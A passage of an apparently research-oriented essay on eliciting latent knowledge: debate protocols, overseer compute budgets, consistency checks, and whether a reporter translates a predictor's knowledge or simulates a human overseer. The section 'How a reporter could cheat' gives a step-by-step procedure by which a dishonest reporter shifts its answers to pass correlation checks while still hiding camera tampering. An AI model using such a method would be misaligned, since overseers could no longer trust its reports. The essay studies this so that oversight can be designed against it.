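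Developers could make memorization harder by adding cheap labels. Mallen and Belrose tested mixtures in which a weaker model wrote some of the labels at a tenth of the price of high-quality ones. Buying only cheap labels worked best when the budget could cover at most 64 high-quality labels. A mixture worked best when it could cover 256 to 512, and buying only high-quality labels worked best when it could cover 1,024 or more.

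Apart from accuracy, labels made with little computation have another disadvantage for training a reporter, because a simulator can match them by working out what an overseer with little computation would say. If 90% of the labels are of this kind, only 10% of the simulator's score depends on the overseer with more computation.

### Where the computation would come from

At one person-hour each, 100,000 labels would take 50 people about a year, which a large developer could afford. But people can't do a thousand times more thinking when the predictor gets a thousand times bigger, so almost all of the extra computation has to come from AI helpers.

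Christiano and colleagues mention three methods for training helpers that people can trust: debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modeling. All three rely on breaking a task into smaller and smaller subtasks until a person can evaluate the smallest directly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has fully specified these methods and that they could fail in many ways. They assume the methods work anyway, because Christiano thinks the most serious difficulties would remain even if they did.

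One of those difficulties is eliciting latent knowledge, which they don't expect any of the three methods to achieve alone. Here the methods only have to use a large amount of computation to answer the training questions correctly.

Suppose the question is whether the diamond is safe. The helpers might break it down into ten smaller questions, such as whether anyone could have altered the camera's memory. If they break each of those into ten, and do the same once more, they get 1,000 small questions. A budget of 3 million forward passes allows 3,000 for each, ignoring the computation needed to combine the answers. Someone who spent a minute checking each small answer would need almost 17 hours for one label. Doing this for 100,000 labels would take more than 800 years of full-time work.

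The human part of the work therefore has to grow much more slowly than the rest. In iterated amplification, developers train a model to give the answers a person would reach with help from the current models, then use it as a better helper in the next round. In debate, two models argue about the answer, and a person looks at only a small part of the argument.

### Debates with a cheap judge

The original theory of debate assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which an honest debater can win with limited computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

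Suppose answering a question takes T steps, some of which depend on human judgment. One debater, Alice, writes out the result of every step. The other, Bob, points to a step that he claims is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself.

In this version, the judge and the debaters can question separate copies of each debater. The copies can't communicate, which makes it harder for them to lie consistently. The debaters' time is O(T log T), and the judge's time is O(l log T), where l is the length of a question put to a person. The number of these questions doesn't depend on T.

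Another version doesn't use the separate copies. Alice describes the state of the computation halfway through, and Bob chooses the half that he thinks contains a mistake. They repeat this until a single step is left, which takes 22 rounds if T is 3 million. The judge's time is O(S log T), where S is the amount of memory the computation uses.

If each step takes one forward pass and the constant factor is one, two debaters with 3 million passes between them can argue about a computation of around 90,000 steps. The overseer's label would depend on all 90,000 steps, even though a person checked only one of them.

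*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how many bits of a debate the judge has to read. Suppose the computation is a circuit of G logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the output of every gate, and the other, Bob, names one he disputes. The judge reads the name of the gate, Alice's value for it, and the values of its two inputs. This takes log₂ G + 3 bits, or about 25 for a circuit of 3 million gates. The paper's more general result assumes all-powerful debaters, but this protocol only requires them to evaluate the circuit.

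People don't always give the same judgment, and small differences can add up over a long computation. The 2023 paper uses K to measure how much they add up. If the probability of a given human judgment changes by at most δ at every step, the probability of a given final answer changes by at most about Kδ. The debaters' time is then O(K²T log T), the judge's time is O(K² + l log T), and the number of human judgments is O(K²).

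The number of samples of human judgment the judge needs can be very large even if it doesn't grow with T. In the published protocol, with K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million samples to settle one disputed step. That figure depends on constants chosen for the proof, and a computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones, so it isn't an estimate of what a real debate would need. Still, a figure this large means the theorem alone can't establish that human oversight would be practical.

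Both versions also require the debaters to be able to write out an argument that a person could check in full with enough time. Many useful computations may not have such an explanation.

### Arguments whose flaws nobody can find

Debaters can avoid writing out the whole argument if Alice breaks down only the claim in dispute. But a dishonest debater can break an easy question down into very hard ones. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large number that is the product of two primes. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Both debaters know from a fast test that the number isn't prime, so they know that at least one of her claims is false. But Bob would have to factor the number to find out which one, and that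 may take far more computation than he has.

The solution is to let Bob be uncertain. Alice, now the prover, breaks a claim down into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each combination of answers. Alice then picks a subclaim whose estimate she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They continue for d rounds, and a human judges only at the end. If one of the subclaims is false but neither debater can tell which, Bob can give each a probability of 1/q of being false. Alice can't reliably find a large error in those estimates, so she gains little by challenging them.

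The main theorem puts an upper bound on how much computation a good estimator needs, relative to the prover. For questions of length n, a circuit of size O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²) whose gates can each run the prover is enough to limit the prover's average gain from wrong answers to η. A whole debate takes O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d³/η²) runs of the prover.

The number of runs gets very large unless q is small. The factor q × 2^(3q) is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 10^10 for ten. With three subclaims, five rounds, a question length of 1,000 and η = 0.01, the formula gives about 2 × 10^12 runs if the constant factor is one. The illustration's label budget is 3 million forward passes. A trained network might need far less than this upper limit, but the theorem doesn't show that a debate would fit the budget. The proof also doesn't provide a way to train the estimator, because its procedure for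 constructing one requires the true answers.

An honest prover also needs an argument that doesn't depend too much on any one subclaim. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if an error probability of at most ε for each subclaim gives an error probability of at most ρε for the conclusion. For example, suppose that a conclusion is true if most studies support it, and that two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 4. If an argument has q steps that must all be correct, ρ is q. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem that came from an earlier definition of stability.)

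A prover with only unstable arguments can lose even when its answer is correct. This is safer than accepting false answers, but the training set would then lack correct labels for questions whose answers depend on long chains of exact reasoning. Those could be some of the most useful questions, because such reasoning is often hard to replace with a quick guess.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks one of her subclaims at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each one matters, and the debate continues with that subclaim. If Alice's original claim is false, a debate with d levels catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

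With 99 subclaims at each of five levels, a full check would involve about 9.5 billion of the smallest claims. If ρ is 4, a single debate has at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false claim, so about 3,000 debates are enough to catch it with 95% probability. Each debate ends with one human judgment, so at a minute per judgment, one label would still take about 50 hours. Li and colleagues also prove that the number of human judgments must grow in proportion to ρ^d for any protocol that can only ask people for judgments and can't examine how they reach them.

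| Protocol | Computation by the debaters | Human judgments | What the argument has to be like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doubly-efficient, consistent judgments | O(T log T) | A fixed number | A person could check it in full |
| Doubly-efficient, variable judgments | O(K²T log T) | O(K²) | A person could check it in full |
| Prover-estimator | O(q × 2^(3q) × n × d³/η²) runs of the prover | In the last round only | Stable |
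| Sensitivity-based | O(ρ^d log n) debates | One per debate | Stable |

The new protocol's guarantee holds for every question, while the prover-estimator guarantee holds only on average. An average guarantee allows debaters to get some kinds of question wrong every time, and such systematic label errors favor the simulator.

### When extra computation raises the simulation cost

Simulating the overseer requires at most as much computation as the overseer used, because a simulator could repeat everything the overseer did. It will use less if there is a faster way to match the overseer's answers.

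Under a speed penalty with weight λ, one wrong answer adds as much to the loss as 1/λ operations. Take a predictor that uses 10^16 operations for a forecast, which is past the crossover point in the earlier illustration. Translation takes 10^13 operations, and simulating an unaided overseer takes 10^12. Now suppose that the overseer uses AI helpers, with a budget equal to 3,000 forecasts, and that this changes 1% of the labels. If λ is 10^-15 and the predictor knows all the answers, the losses are:

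| Reporter | Operations | Wrong answers | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct translator | 10^13 | 0% | 0.010 |
| Simulator of the unaided overseer | 10^12 | 1% | 0.011 |
| Simulator that repeats all of the aided overseer's work | 3 × 10^19 | 0% | 30,000 |

Repeating all the overseer's work is far too expensive to be worthwhile. The translator's closest rival is the simulator of the unaided overseer, which accepts a few wrong answers to save computation. The translator beats it when

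share of labels changed > λ × (translation cost − cost of simulating the unaided overseer).

Here the right-hand side is 0.9%. If the helpers only confirm what the overseer already believed, the share is zero and the simulator that uses less computation wins, no matter how much computation went into the labels.

Developers could use a smaller λ, so that fewer labels would have to change. Setting λ to 10^-17 lowers the threshold to 0.009%, and repeating all the overseer's work would still take far too much computation. But a reporter could then use up to 10^17 operations to correct a single answer, ten times as many as the predictor uses for a whole forecast. This would allow more simulators that do some of the extra reasoning.

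Developers could fairly easily measure how many labels change by having the overseer answer twice for a sample of scenes, once with a small compute budget and again with the full one. They could then save the full-budget labels for the kinds of scenes where the answers often differ. Mallen and Belrose tried something similar, choosing high-quality labels for the examples that a model was least sure about. At one budget, accuracy rose from 77% to 79%, which was within the margin of error, and at larger budgets it didn't rise at all. But they were trying to improve accuracy, so they didn't test whether choosing labels this way would increase the computation needed to simulate the overseer.

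The scenes with changed labels also shouldn't be easy to recognize. Otherwise, a mixed reporter could translate only in those scenes, as it could with the encrypted messages.

Developers also need the predictor's internal state to contain the new answers. An overseer with 3,000 times the predictor's computation could easily find facts that the predictor missed. For example, helpers might work out from faint reflections that there was a second robber, while the predictor forecast the footage well enough without representing one. The translator could then only guess at the helpers' label, even though the label was correct.

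Suppose this happens with half of the changed labels in the illustration, and the translator gets all of those wrong. Its total loss rises to 0.015, while the simulator of the unaided overseer stays at 0.011 and now has the lower loss. More computation for the overseer can therefore make things worse if it mostly produces answers that the predictor doesn't have.

The most useful labels are again for presolved questions, where the translator can reuse the predictor's work. If the predictor solved such a question within a single forecast, an overseer with enough computation for 3,000 forecasts could answer it even if its helpers used 1,000 times as much computation as the predictor. The helpers might still fail if the answer depends on something that the predictor learned in training but the helpers can't explain.

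The most serious objection to giving the overseer more computation is that a simulator needs only the overseer's answer, and a trained network may find a shortcut to it. In the debate about the prime number, the fast test gives the answer without searching for factors. Some oversight methods even depend on such shortcuts. Iterated amplification trains a fast model to reproduce a slower overseer's answers, and the debaters in the 2023 paper have to predict human judgments instead of asking for them. The best reply is that some searches, like the one for a 40-bit key, have no known shortcut, so reading the answer from the predictor's state may take less computation than any other method. But this reply covers only questions that require such a search, and a reporter could still read just those answers from the predictor's state and simulate the overseer for the rest.

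Developers could look for shortcuts by training another model to predict the computation-intensive labels from the footage and actions, without access to the predictor's state. If it matched the labels using little computation, they would know that simulating the overseer doesn't require much, however much the overseer had used. A failure would be weaker evidence that no shortcut exists, because a better-trained model might still find one.

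## Checking answers for consistency across many inputs

The overseer can also make simulation harder without thinking longer about any one scene. A human simulator works out each answer separately, so its answers over many scenes may form patterns that make no sense, even if each answer looks fine alone. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest running the same predictor on many inputs and penalizing reporters whose answers are inconsistent.

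These checks need no labels. The overseer only has to judge whether a pattern of answers is believable, so the checks can include scenes that would fool the overseer. They can also take fairly little compute. Asking about 100 scenes takes 100 forecasts, whereas the overseer's budget in the earlier illustration allowed 3,000 for a single label.

### Scenes that are nearly the same

One kind of check compares two scenes with almost identical actions and footage, where the tampering is obvious in only one. If the reporter describes tampering only in that scene, it may be tracking what the overseer can see. In one example, a robber puts up a screen faster on each attempt, and the simulator's answer suddenly flips on the tenth.

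Sam Marks won a prize in the Alignment Research Center's contest for proposing to penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. This penalty requires a measure of how much the world has changed, and the obvious choice is the distance between the predictor's internal states.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes its state but reverses the meaning, so honest answers change abruptly, while a simulator's answers may change more smoothly. Training the predictor to use a smoother representation might not help, because small changes in the world can also have large effects. For example, a slightly different push can leave a ball in a very different place a few seconds later.

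### Two provers in separate rooms

Developers don't need a measure of similarity if they choose sets of scenes at random and look for patterns in the answers. The reporter then answers questions about one scene without information about which others the overseer will compare it with. There are exponentially many possible sets, so it can't account for each one. Christiano and colleagues hope a speed penalty could make answering honestly the least computationally demanding way to stay consistent.

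They compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers, who have unlimited computation and try to convince a verifier who has little. Suppose someone claims to have colored a map with three colors so that no two neighboring countries match. The claim is false because the map has four countries that all border each other. The verifier picks a country at random and asks for its color, then repeats this, possibly with the same country.

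A prover who hears both questions can always pass by repeating the color if the country is the same and changing it if not. Two provers in separate rooms, who hear one question each, can only follow a plan they made beforehand. With three colors for four countries, any plan fails on at least two of the 16 possible pairs of questions. The provers therefore fail each round with probability at least 1/8, and have less than a 1% chance of passing 40 rounds.

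In general, a verifier who runs in polynomial time and accepts a small chance of error can use one prover to check exactly the claims in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. With two provers who can't communicate, such a verifier can check exactly the claims in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Most complexity theorists believe NEXP is much larger than PSPACE.

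Christiano and colleagues add that dishonest provers generally can't find a consistent story even in exponential time. This is true if some problems in NEXP take more than exponential time to solve, which is also widely believed but unproven.

Separate runs of the reporter correspond to the separate provers. The runs share the same weights, but the analogy still holds because provers may agree on a plan in advance. More importantly, the verifier in the theorem has a test that almost always catches a false claim, whereas the overseer has only beliefs about how the world usually works, and some of those are wrong. The theorem is also about the hardest problems in each class, so it doesn't show that a false story about a diamond is hard to maintain.

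### A correlation that gives the simulator away

Christiano and colleagues give an example of a pattern an overseer might notice. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. In one set of scenes, the SmartVault stops the robber 1% of the time, and 1% of the time it tampers with the camera so that the diamond appears safe.

Let X be an innocent-looking property of the actions, such as accessing one memory location over and over, which can corrupt nearby memory. The predictor understands this, and puts the probability of tampering given X at 49%. The overseer can notice X but doesn't see why it matters, and stays at 1%. Suppose both put the probability of stopping the robber at 1% and treat it as independent of tampering. The footage shows a diamond if either happens, so the probability of such footage given X is

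predictor: 1 − 0.51 × 0.99 = 49.5%,

overseer: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 2.0%.

The simulator uses the predictor's footage, which shows a diamond in 49.5% of the scenes with X. In each of these, it reproduces the overseer's inference and assigns a probability of 0.01/0.0199, or 50.3%, to tampering and the same to the diamond being safe. It assigns 0.0001/0.0199, or 0.5%, to both together. In the other scenes, it assigns zero probability to tampering and to the diamond being safe. Multiplying the probabilities from the diamond scenes by 49.5% therefore gives the simulator's averages over all the scenes with X.

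| Given X | Human simulator | Direct translator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tampering | 24.9% | 49% |
| Diamond safe | 24.9% | 1% |
| Both | 0.25% | 0.49% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 6.2% | 0.49% |

(Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for the simulator's probability of both. That seems to be the figure for scenes where a diamond appears, before averaging over the rest.)

What gives the simulator away is the negative correlation between tampering and the diamond being safe. The correlation coefficient is about −0.32 for the simulator and zero for the translator. It arises because the footage shows a diamond more often than the overseer's net predicts. Write r for the ratio of the two frequencies, here about 25. Then the simulator's answers imply

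probability of tampering = r × 1%,

probability that the diamond is safe = r × 1%,

probability of both = r × 0.01%.

If the two were independent, the last figure would be r² × 0.01%. The correlation is therefore negative when r is above one and positive when r is below one, which happens when the overseer expects a diamond to appear more often than it does. If the overseer were right about the footage, r would be one and the correlation would be zero.

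To run the check, developers have the reporter answer four questions about many scenes: whether X holds, whether there was tampering, whether the diamond is safe, and whether it looks safe. From the answers, developers can tell whether the overseer's estimate is too high or too low given X, and therefore which sign of correlation to penalize.

The sample has to include scenes where no diamond appears. In scenes where one does appear, at least one of the two events must have happened, so even honest answers about the events are negatively correlated.

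In reality, stopping the robber and tampering might not be independent, perhaps because the SmartVault has the resources for only one. The translator's answers would then be negatively correlated too. Christiano and colleagues point out that the simulator's answers would still be more negatively correlated for any X that makes a diamond appear more often than the overseer expects.

### How a reporter could cheat

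A reporter can get a low penalty just by looking consistent under the checks a person can apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story will always pass these checks. If none did, consistency alone would determine the truth, but people usually need other criteria, such as a preference for simple theories, to choose between consistent explanations.

The Alignment Research Center found a similar gap in contest entries that rewarded a reporter when its answers helped another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A dishonest reporter could use its answers as a code, choosing them arbitrarily wherever the overseer didn't know the truth. Consistency constraints might make such a code much harder to compute, since the made-up answers would have to agree with one another. But some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, have almost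 no connection to the other answers. Developers could leave out irrelevant questions, but when tampering is plausible, the overseer also can't determine many relevant facts from the footage, including whether any tampering occurred.

For the correlation check, Christiano and colleagues sketch a cheating procedure:

1. Use the human simulator to get an initial probability distribution over the variables in the overseer's net.
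2. Look for properties X, Y and Z such that X holds in the current scene and simulation would produce a large correlation between Y and Z given X.
3. Find out whether that correlation would be positive or negative.
4. Shift the probabilities of Y and Z to push the correlation the other way, without changing what the footage is likely to show.
5. Repeat this for enough sets of properties that the lower consistency penalty outweighs any increase in the answer loss.

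In the example, Y is tampering and Z is the diamond being safe. The reporter can remove the correlation by reporting more often that both happened. If it reports both in 8.4% of the scenes with X, and each one alone in 20.6%, then it reports each in 28.9% overall. Since 0.289 × 0.289 is about 0.084, the two look independent and the reporter passes the check. But it still reports that the diamond is safe 29 times as often as the translator does.

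The simulator could even shift the probabilities further and look more consistent than the translator. Ideally, the translator would have the lowest possible consistency penalty, but this is hard to arrange because the overseer's beliefs contain systematic errors. Christiano and colleagues say they have very little idea whether this rules out the whole approach.

### The step that grows with the predictor

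Most of this procedure depends only on the overseer's net, so the compute it requires stays the same as the predictor grows. Step 3 is the exception, because the reporter needs the predictor's predictions to determine which way the overseer is wrong about the footage given X. The straightforward way to get them is to run the predictor on several scenes with X.

This would take far more computation than translation. In the earlier illustration, the predictor uses 10^16 operations per forecast, and translating its internal state takes 10^13. Running the predictor on ten more scenes takes 10^17 operations, 10,000 times as many as translating.

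However, the reporter wouldn't have to do this for every question. The direction of the overseer's error depends on X, not on the particular scene, so training could store it in the reporter's weights. That would work for a short list of properties. It would be harder if developers kept finding new ones to check, because a penalty on description length would increase as the list grew.

Christiano and colleagues describe another way to avoid step 3, using a model of intermediate size. Suppose the overseer's net has size N, the intermediate model 2N, and the predictor 10^12 × N. When the intermediate model's answer differs from the overseer's, the overseer's is probably wrong. The reporter can therefore use the intermediate model to estimate the direction of the overseer's error without running the predictor on other scenes.

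If translation takes computation equal to a thousandth of the predictor's size, that is 10^9 × N. A million runs of the intermediate model take 2 × 10^6 × N, which is 500 times less. The counterexample therefore restores the crossover, because the computation needed to cheat no longer depends on the predictor's size.

### What the intermediate model misses

Lukas Finnveden objected in an online exchange that the intermediate model will fail to capture many things the predictor does. He imagined two ways to tamper, X1, the memory trick, which the intermediate model can detect, and X2, a hack too strange for it to detect. On checks that involve only X1, the reporter with the intermediate model and the translator both pass, but the translator is slower. On checks that involve X2, the intermediate model doesn't detect the overseer's error, so the reporter that uses it leaves the suspicious correlation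 in place and fails. Finnveden concluded that developers should be able to weight the penalties so that the translator wins.

One of the authors of the 2021 report replied. Xu, in *All of Mark Xu's Comments + Replies*, agreed that the translator does slightly better on the consistency checks, but said that the other reporter can make up for this by being faster or simpler. Write C(I) and C(T) for the average inconsistency of the reporter with the intermediate model and of the translator, and w for the weight on consistency. If their answer losses are equal and the only other penalty is on time, with weight λ, the translator wins when

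w × (C(I) − C(T)) > λ × (translation cost − cost of using the intermediate model).

Developers could raise w, or rank reporters by consistency first and use the other penalties only to break ties. But Xu warned that the overseer's mistakes about some correlations could make the translator look less consistent than its rival. The left-hand side would then be negative, and raising w would favor the rival.

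Finnveden also asked why the difference in consistency should be small. He expected a model of size 2N to correct only a small fraction of the disagreements between a model of size N and one of size 10^12 × N. Xu answered that the largest model isn't that much better at prediction than the intermediate one. He thought a vague guess at the size of the overseer's error removes most of the correlation, and that the largest correlations probably come from errors the intermediate model can also detect.

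We can use the memory example to test the part about vague guesses. Suppose the reporter's inference uses the intermediate model's probability of tampering given X instead of the overseer's.

| Probability of tampering used for inference | Tampering reported | Diamond reported safe | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (the overseer's) | 24.9% | 24.9% | −0.32 |
| 5% | 41.6% | 8.3% | −0.22 |
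| 20% | 47.6% | 2.4% | −0.09 |
| 49% (the predictor's) | 49% | 1% | 0 |

A guess of 20%, less than half the correct figure, removes almost three-quarters of the correlation, as Xu's argument suggests, while a guess of 5% removes less than a third. For X2, the intermediate model would presumably stay near 1%, and the correlation would remain. Better guesses also bring the answers closer to the truth, so a reporter that passed the check this way would be more honest about the tricks its intermediate model understands.

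Xu's claim about the largest correlations is harder to assess, because neither he nor Finnveden measured how many disagreements a slightly larger model would catch. The way developers choose the checks also matters. Xu's argument is about most checks, but the 2021 report recommends in its pseudocode that developers search for tests that expose a reporter instead of relying on random ones. Such a search could concentrate on tricks like X2, although it might also find more cases where the translator contradicts the overseer's mistaken beliefs.

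Finnveden considered a reporter that translates on hard questions and relies on the intermediate model only when it is confident that this model understands everything relevant. The reporter would need a way to tell these two kinds of question apart without much computation. It would also have trouble with random samples, because a scene it draws to study X1 might also contain X2, and then it would have to translate that scene.

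Finnveden added that when the intermediate model understands the situation, giving its answer takes less work than repeatedly adjusting a false one. A reporter that gave the intermediate model's answer on easy questions and translated on hard ones seemed acceptable to him.

Finally, he asked whether any counterexample would remain if the translator always had the lowest expected consistency penalty. Xu said it wouldn't be clear that the counterexample could be extended to such a check, although he suspected it could. Xu said he would be excited to see a check with that property, and interested in basically any concrete check that seemed workable.

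### Why a reporter is consistent

Christiano and colleagues also suggest examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. For instance, if a diamond is in the room after ten minutes, people expect it to be there after eleven. The predictor might have one neuron for each of these facts, with a strong connection between them. A translator that reads the two neurons gives consistent answers because of that connection, and someone could verify this without running the whole predictor many times.

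A simulator's answers are consistent because it searches for a story that fits the overseer's expectations. Explaining why the search succeeds requires explaining first the patterns in the footage and then how the simulator turns them into consistent answers. Training could therefore penalize long explanations of consistency, which might favor the translator more reliably than penalizing running time. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues said this was probably the approach they were most excited about, but they had no good definition of a "reason" for consistency and no settled way to use one in training.

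## When overseer and predictor grow together

The crossover argument treats the overseer as fixed unless developers decide to add computation. But as the reader who questioned Christiano pointed out, a project that has the resources for a bigger predictor can also give the overseer more help. If so, the computation needed to simulate the overseer grows along with the computation needed to translate the predictor's internal state.

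Christiano suspects that there is a limit to what people can learn by doing science. If so, the description length of a simulator may stop growing. If the best model of the world that people can reach fits in 10^9 bits, a simulator won't need a longer model however many helpers the overseer has, but a translator for a big enough predictor will exceed that length. Computation has no obvious limit like this, since adding one bit to a key doubles the search for it. Helpers that share the predictor's parameters may add little length, but they still take time to run.

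### Comparing the growth rates

The earlier estimate gave the overseer 6sND/L operations per label, where N is the predictor's parameters, D its training tokens, L the number of labels, and s the extra share of training compute. Suppose that translation takes a × N^b operations. Then

overseer's budget / translation cost = (6sD/aL) × N^(1−b).

If D/L stays fixed, the first bracket is constant. The overseer's budget then grows faster than the compute needed for translation when b is below 1, at the same rate when b is 1, and more slowly when b is above 1.

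Developers usually train bigger networks on more data, though. If D grows in proportion to N and the number of labels stays the same, the budget grows as N² and the dividing line moves to b = 2. For a predictor with 1,000 times as many parameters, the budget per label rises 1,000-fold in the first case and a million-fold in the second:

| b | Growth in translation cost | Faster growth, D/L fixed | Faster growth, D proportional to N, L fixed |
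| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 32 times | Budget | Budget |
| 1 | 1,000 times | Equal | Budget |
| 1.5 | 32,000 times | Translation | Budget |
| 2 | 1 million times | Translation | Equal |
| 2.5 | 32 million times | Translation | Translation |

Even where the translation cost grows faster than the budget for a label, it may take a long time to catch up. In the earlier illustration, the budget for one label was 3 million times the translation cost. With D/L fixed and b = 2, the two become equal once the predictor has grown by a factor of 3 million. With b = 1.5, the predictor must grow by a factor of 9 × 10^12.

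The number of labels may not stay the same as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues thought in 2021 that the reporter might need a lot of data, because the hardest cases are those where an honest reporter is complex compared with the predictor. That makes it harder to hope that a small number of careful labels will be enough. If L and D both have to grow in proportion to N, then D/L is fixed and the dividing line returns to b = 1. If L has to grow as N² while D grows as N, the budget per label doesn't grow.

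### The limit on running time

If b is above 1, the compute needed for translation grows faster than the predictor. If a forecast always takes the same number of forward passes, its compute grows only in proportion to N, so the translator eventually takes longer than the forecast it is reporting on. This happens before translation compute reaches the overseer's budget, and it violates the requirement in Christiano and colleagues' problem statement that the system with the reporter run in similar time to the ordinary system.

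Suppose developers will accept a reporter that adds up to 10% to the computation for a forecast. Translation added 0.1% in the illustration, so it can grow by a factor of 100 relative to the forecast before it reaches the limit. With b = 1.5, it reaches the limit when the predictor is 10,000 times larger. Beyond that size, the translator would require more computation than developers will accept, even if training found it.

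So the largest amount of computation for translation that matters is a tenth of what one forecast takes. The overseer's budget per label was the computation of 3,000 forecasts, 30,000 times as much, and with D/L fixed this ratio is the same for every size of predictor. If simulating the overseer took as much computation as the overseer used, translation would take less than simulation wherever translation was practical.

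This depends on how many forward passes a forecast takes. If bigger predictors use longer chains of computation, such as a million forward passes per forecast instead of 1,000, the same 3 million passes per label are enough for only three forecasts. The budget is then only 30 times the largest acceptable amount of compute for translation.

The bigger problem is that the overseer's budget is an upper limit on the simulation cost, and shortcuts could put the real figure far below it. Suppose the simulation cost grows as the budget to the power g. If g is 1, the simulator has to keep up with everything the overseer adds. If g is 0.5, the overseer has to do four times as much work to make the simulator do twice as much. Over the long run, translation stays cheaper if

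b < g, with D/L fixed,

b < 2g, with D proportional to N and L fixed.

With b = 1 and g = 0.5, translation eventually takes more compute than simulation in the first case, and the compute for both grows at the same rate in the second. If g is 0, the simulator can skip all the added work, so simulation takes the same compute as it would with a fixed overseer. I don't know of any measurement of g, and it probably varies a lot between kinds of question.

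The simulator that the Alignment Research Center considered when judging its contest already copies the limit of a process in which AI helps people train an AI, which helps them train another, and so on. The center accepted that this simulator might be too slow or too complex, or might even answer every question correctly. But an entrant who wanted to rely on this would need a new argument for why the simulator is complex, and a way to make that complexity matter for predicting the training labels.

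### Gradient descent against science

An overseer with more computation doesn't necessarily understand more of what the predictor knows. Gradient descent changes a predictor's parameters in whatever way lowers its loss. People, with or without helpers, change their model of the world by proposing hypotheses, running experiments and following arguments. Christiano and colleagues see no reason to expect the two processes to produce the same knowledge with the same amount of computation. Either could be more efficient for a given kind of knowledge, and their counterexample is a world where gradient descent is much more efficient for some knowledge that matters.

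Suppose assisted science needs k times as much compute as gradient descent to learn the same thing. If developers use an extra s times the training compute for science, the overseer learns about as much as a predictor trained with s/k of the compute. If s is 1% and k is 100, that fraction is one ten-thousandth. Training compute is proportional to the square of the parameter count if data and parameters grow in proportion, so the overseer understands about as much as a predictor with a hundredth as many parameters.

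If k is constant, the overseer's understanding keeps growing, but always stays behind by the same factor. If k rises as the predictor's concepts get stranger, the gap widens. In the worst case, some facts never come within the overseer's budget at any size. (Developers also can't spend the same 1% twice. What they spend on science isn't available for working out individual labels.)

This gap doesn't make simulation require less computation than translation. If translation takes less computation on the training questions, a speed penalty can still favor a translator that reports things the overseer has never heard of. The gap does harm through the labels, because an overseer can't confidently label a scene whose explanation it can't understand, and those may be the scenes where reusing the predictor's inference would save the most computation. If training selects the simulator, the gap also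 determines how much tampering the simulator misses.

A builder in ARC's research game could argue that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can. Christiano and colleagues would accept this as a valid reply, but they don't see how to establish it, since the breaker can keep naming features of the world and claiming that people couldn't learn them. They do think science might have the advantage if the predictor had discovered a deeper level of physics. People could then track how the new structures give rise to the familiar ones, which would also make the right translation easier to identify.

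The overseer could also adopt what gradient descent finds. Imitative generalization, which searches for information that a person can use, would look for the change to the overseer's net that most improves forecasts, penalizing changes that the overseer considers improbable. If this worked, the inefficiency of science would no longer make the overseer's understanding lag behind the predictor's.

But the net with the best forecasts might have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". An overseer who adopted it could forecast the footage without being able to say whether the diamond was safe. The search might also keep the old variable names but change what they stand for, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

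Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of a simulation that contains our whole world. Discovering the code through ordinary science might take tens of thousands of years, but people who already had it might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. Christiano and colleagues still want a procedure that would let people recognize the right match for any net, and trying to find one brings them back to the original problem.

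### Training a reporter while the predictor changes

A predictor also changes during training. A simulator keeps working as long as the predictor represents the footage and the actions in the same way. But if the predictor starts to represent the diamond's position with different variables, or to model atoms instead of objects, the reporter has to learn a new translation.

This gives developers a reason to finish training the predictor before they train the reporter. If they train both at once, the simulator is a stable target for gradient descent, while the translator has to change whenever the predictor does. But if they wait, the reporter has to learn from scratch on a large predictor, where simulating the overseer may already take less computation than translating the predictor's internal state.

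Some contest entries proposed training a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the one before, with a reporter for each. They would penalize the difference between one reporter and the next, instead of the whole reporter. The Alignment Research Center connects this to a hope it considers common in machine learning, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because staying honest takes only small updates.

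Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a simulator takes 10^8 parameters to describe and a translator for the final predictor takes 10^10. A length penalty applied at the end would favor the simulator, which is 100 times shorter. But if the translator grows evenly over 1,000 stages, each stage adds only 10^7 parameters. Switching to a simulator would take 10^8 at any stage, so updating the translator is always the smaller change.

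Once the predictor passed the crossover point, the simulator would run faster than the translator, so an ordinary speed penalty would favor switching to the simulator. Developers would have to keep the penalty too weak to cause that switch.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a fundamentally different way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, for instance, it might start by reasoning about gliders and other objects, then begin to simulate individual cells. It could average the forecasts from the two methods and gradually give the cell simulation more weight. The forecasts would change smoothly, but the translator would need a complete set of cell patterns as soon as the cell simulation had any weight.

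If that takes 10^9 parameters, adding a simulator for the new method takes only a tenth as many. The result would be a mixed reporter that translates when the predictor's knowledge is about objects and simulates the overseer when it is about cells.

A predictor that uses both methods might convert between them itself, for example to simulate an important region cell by cell, and a reporter could reuse that conversion. But the Alignment Research Center is concerned with cases where translation is more complex than either forecasting method. In those cases, the predictor might gain more by improving the new method with the parameters that conversion would require, until it no longer needed the old one.

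### A predictor that already models people

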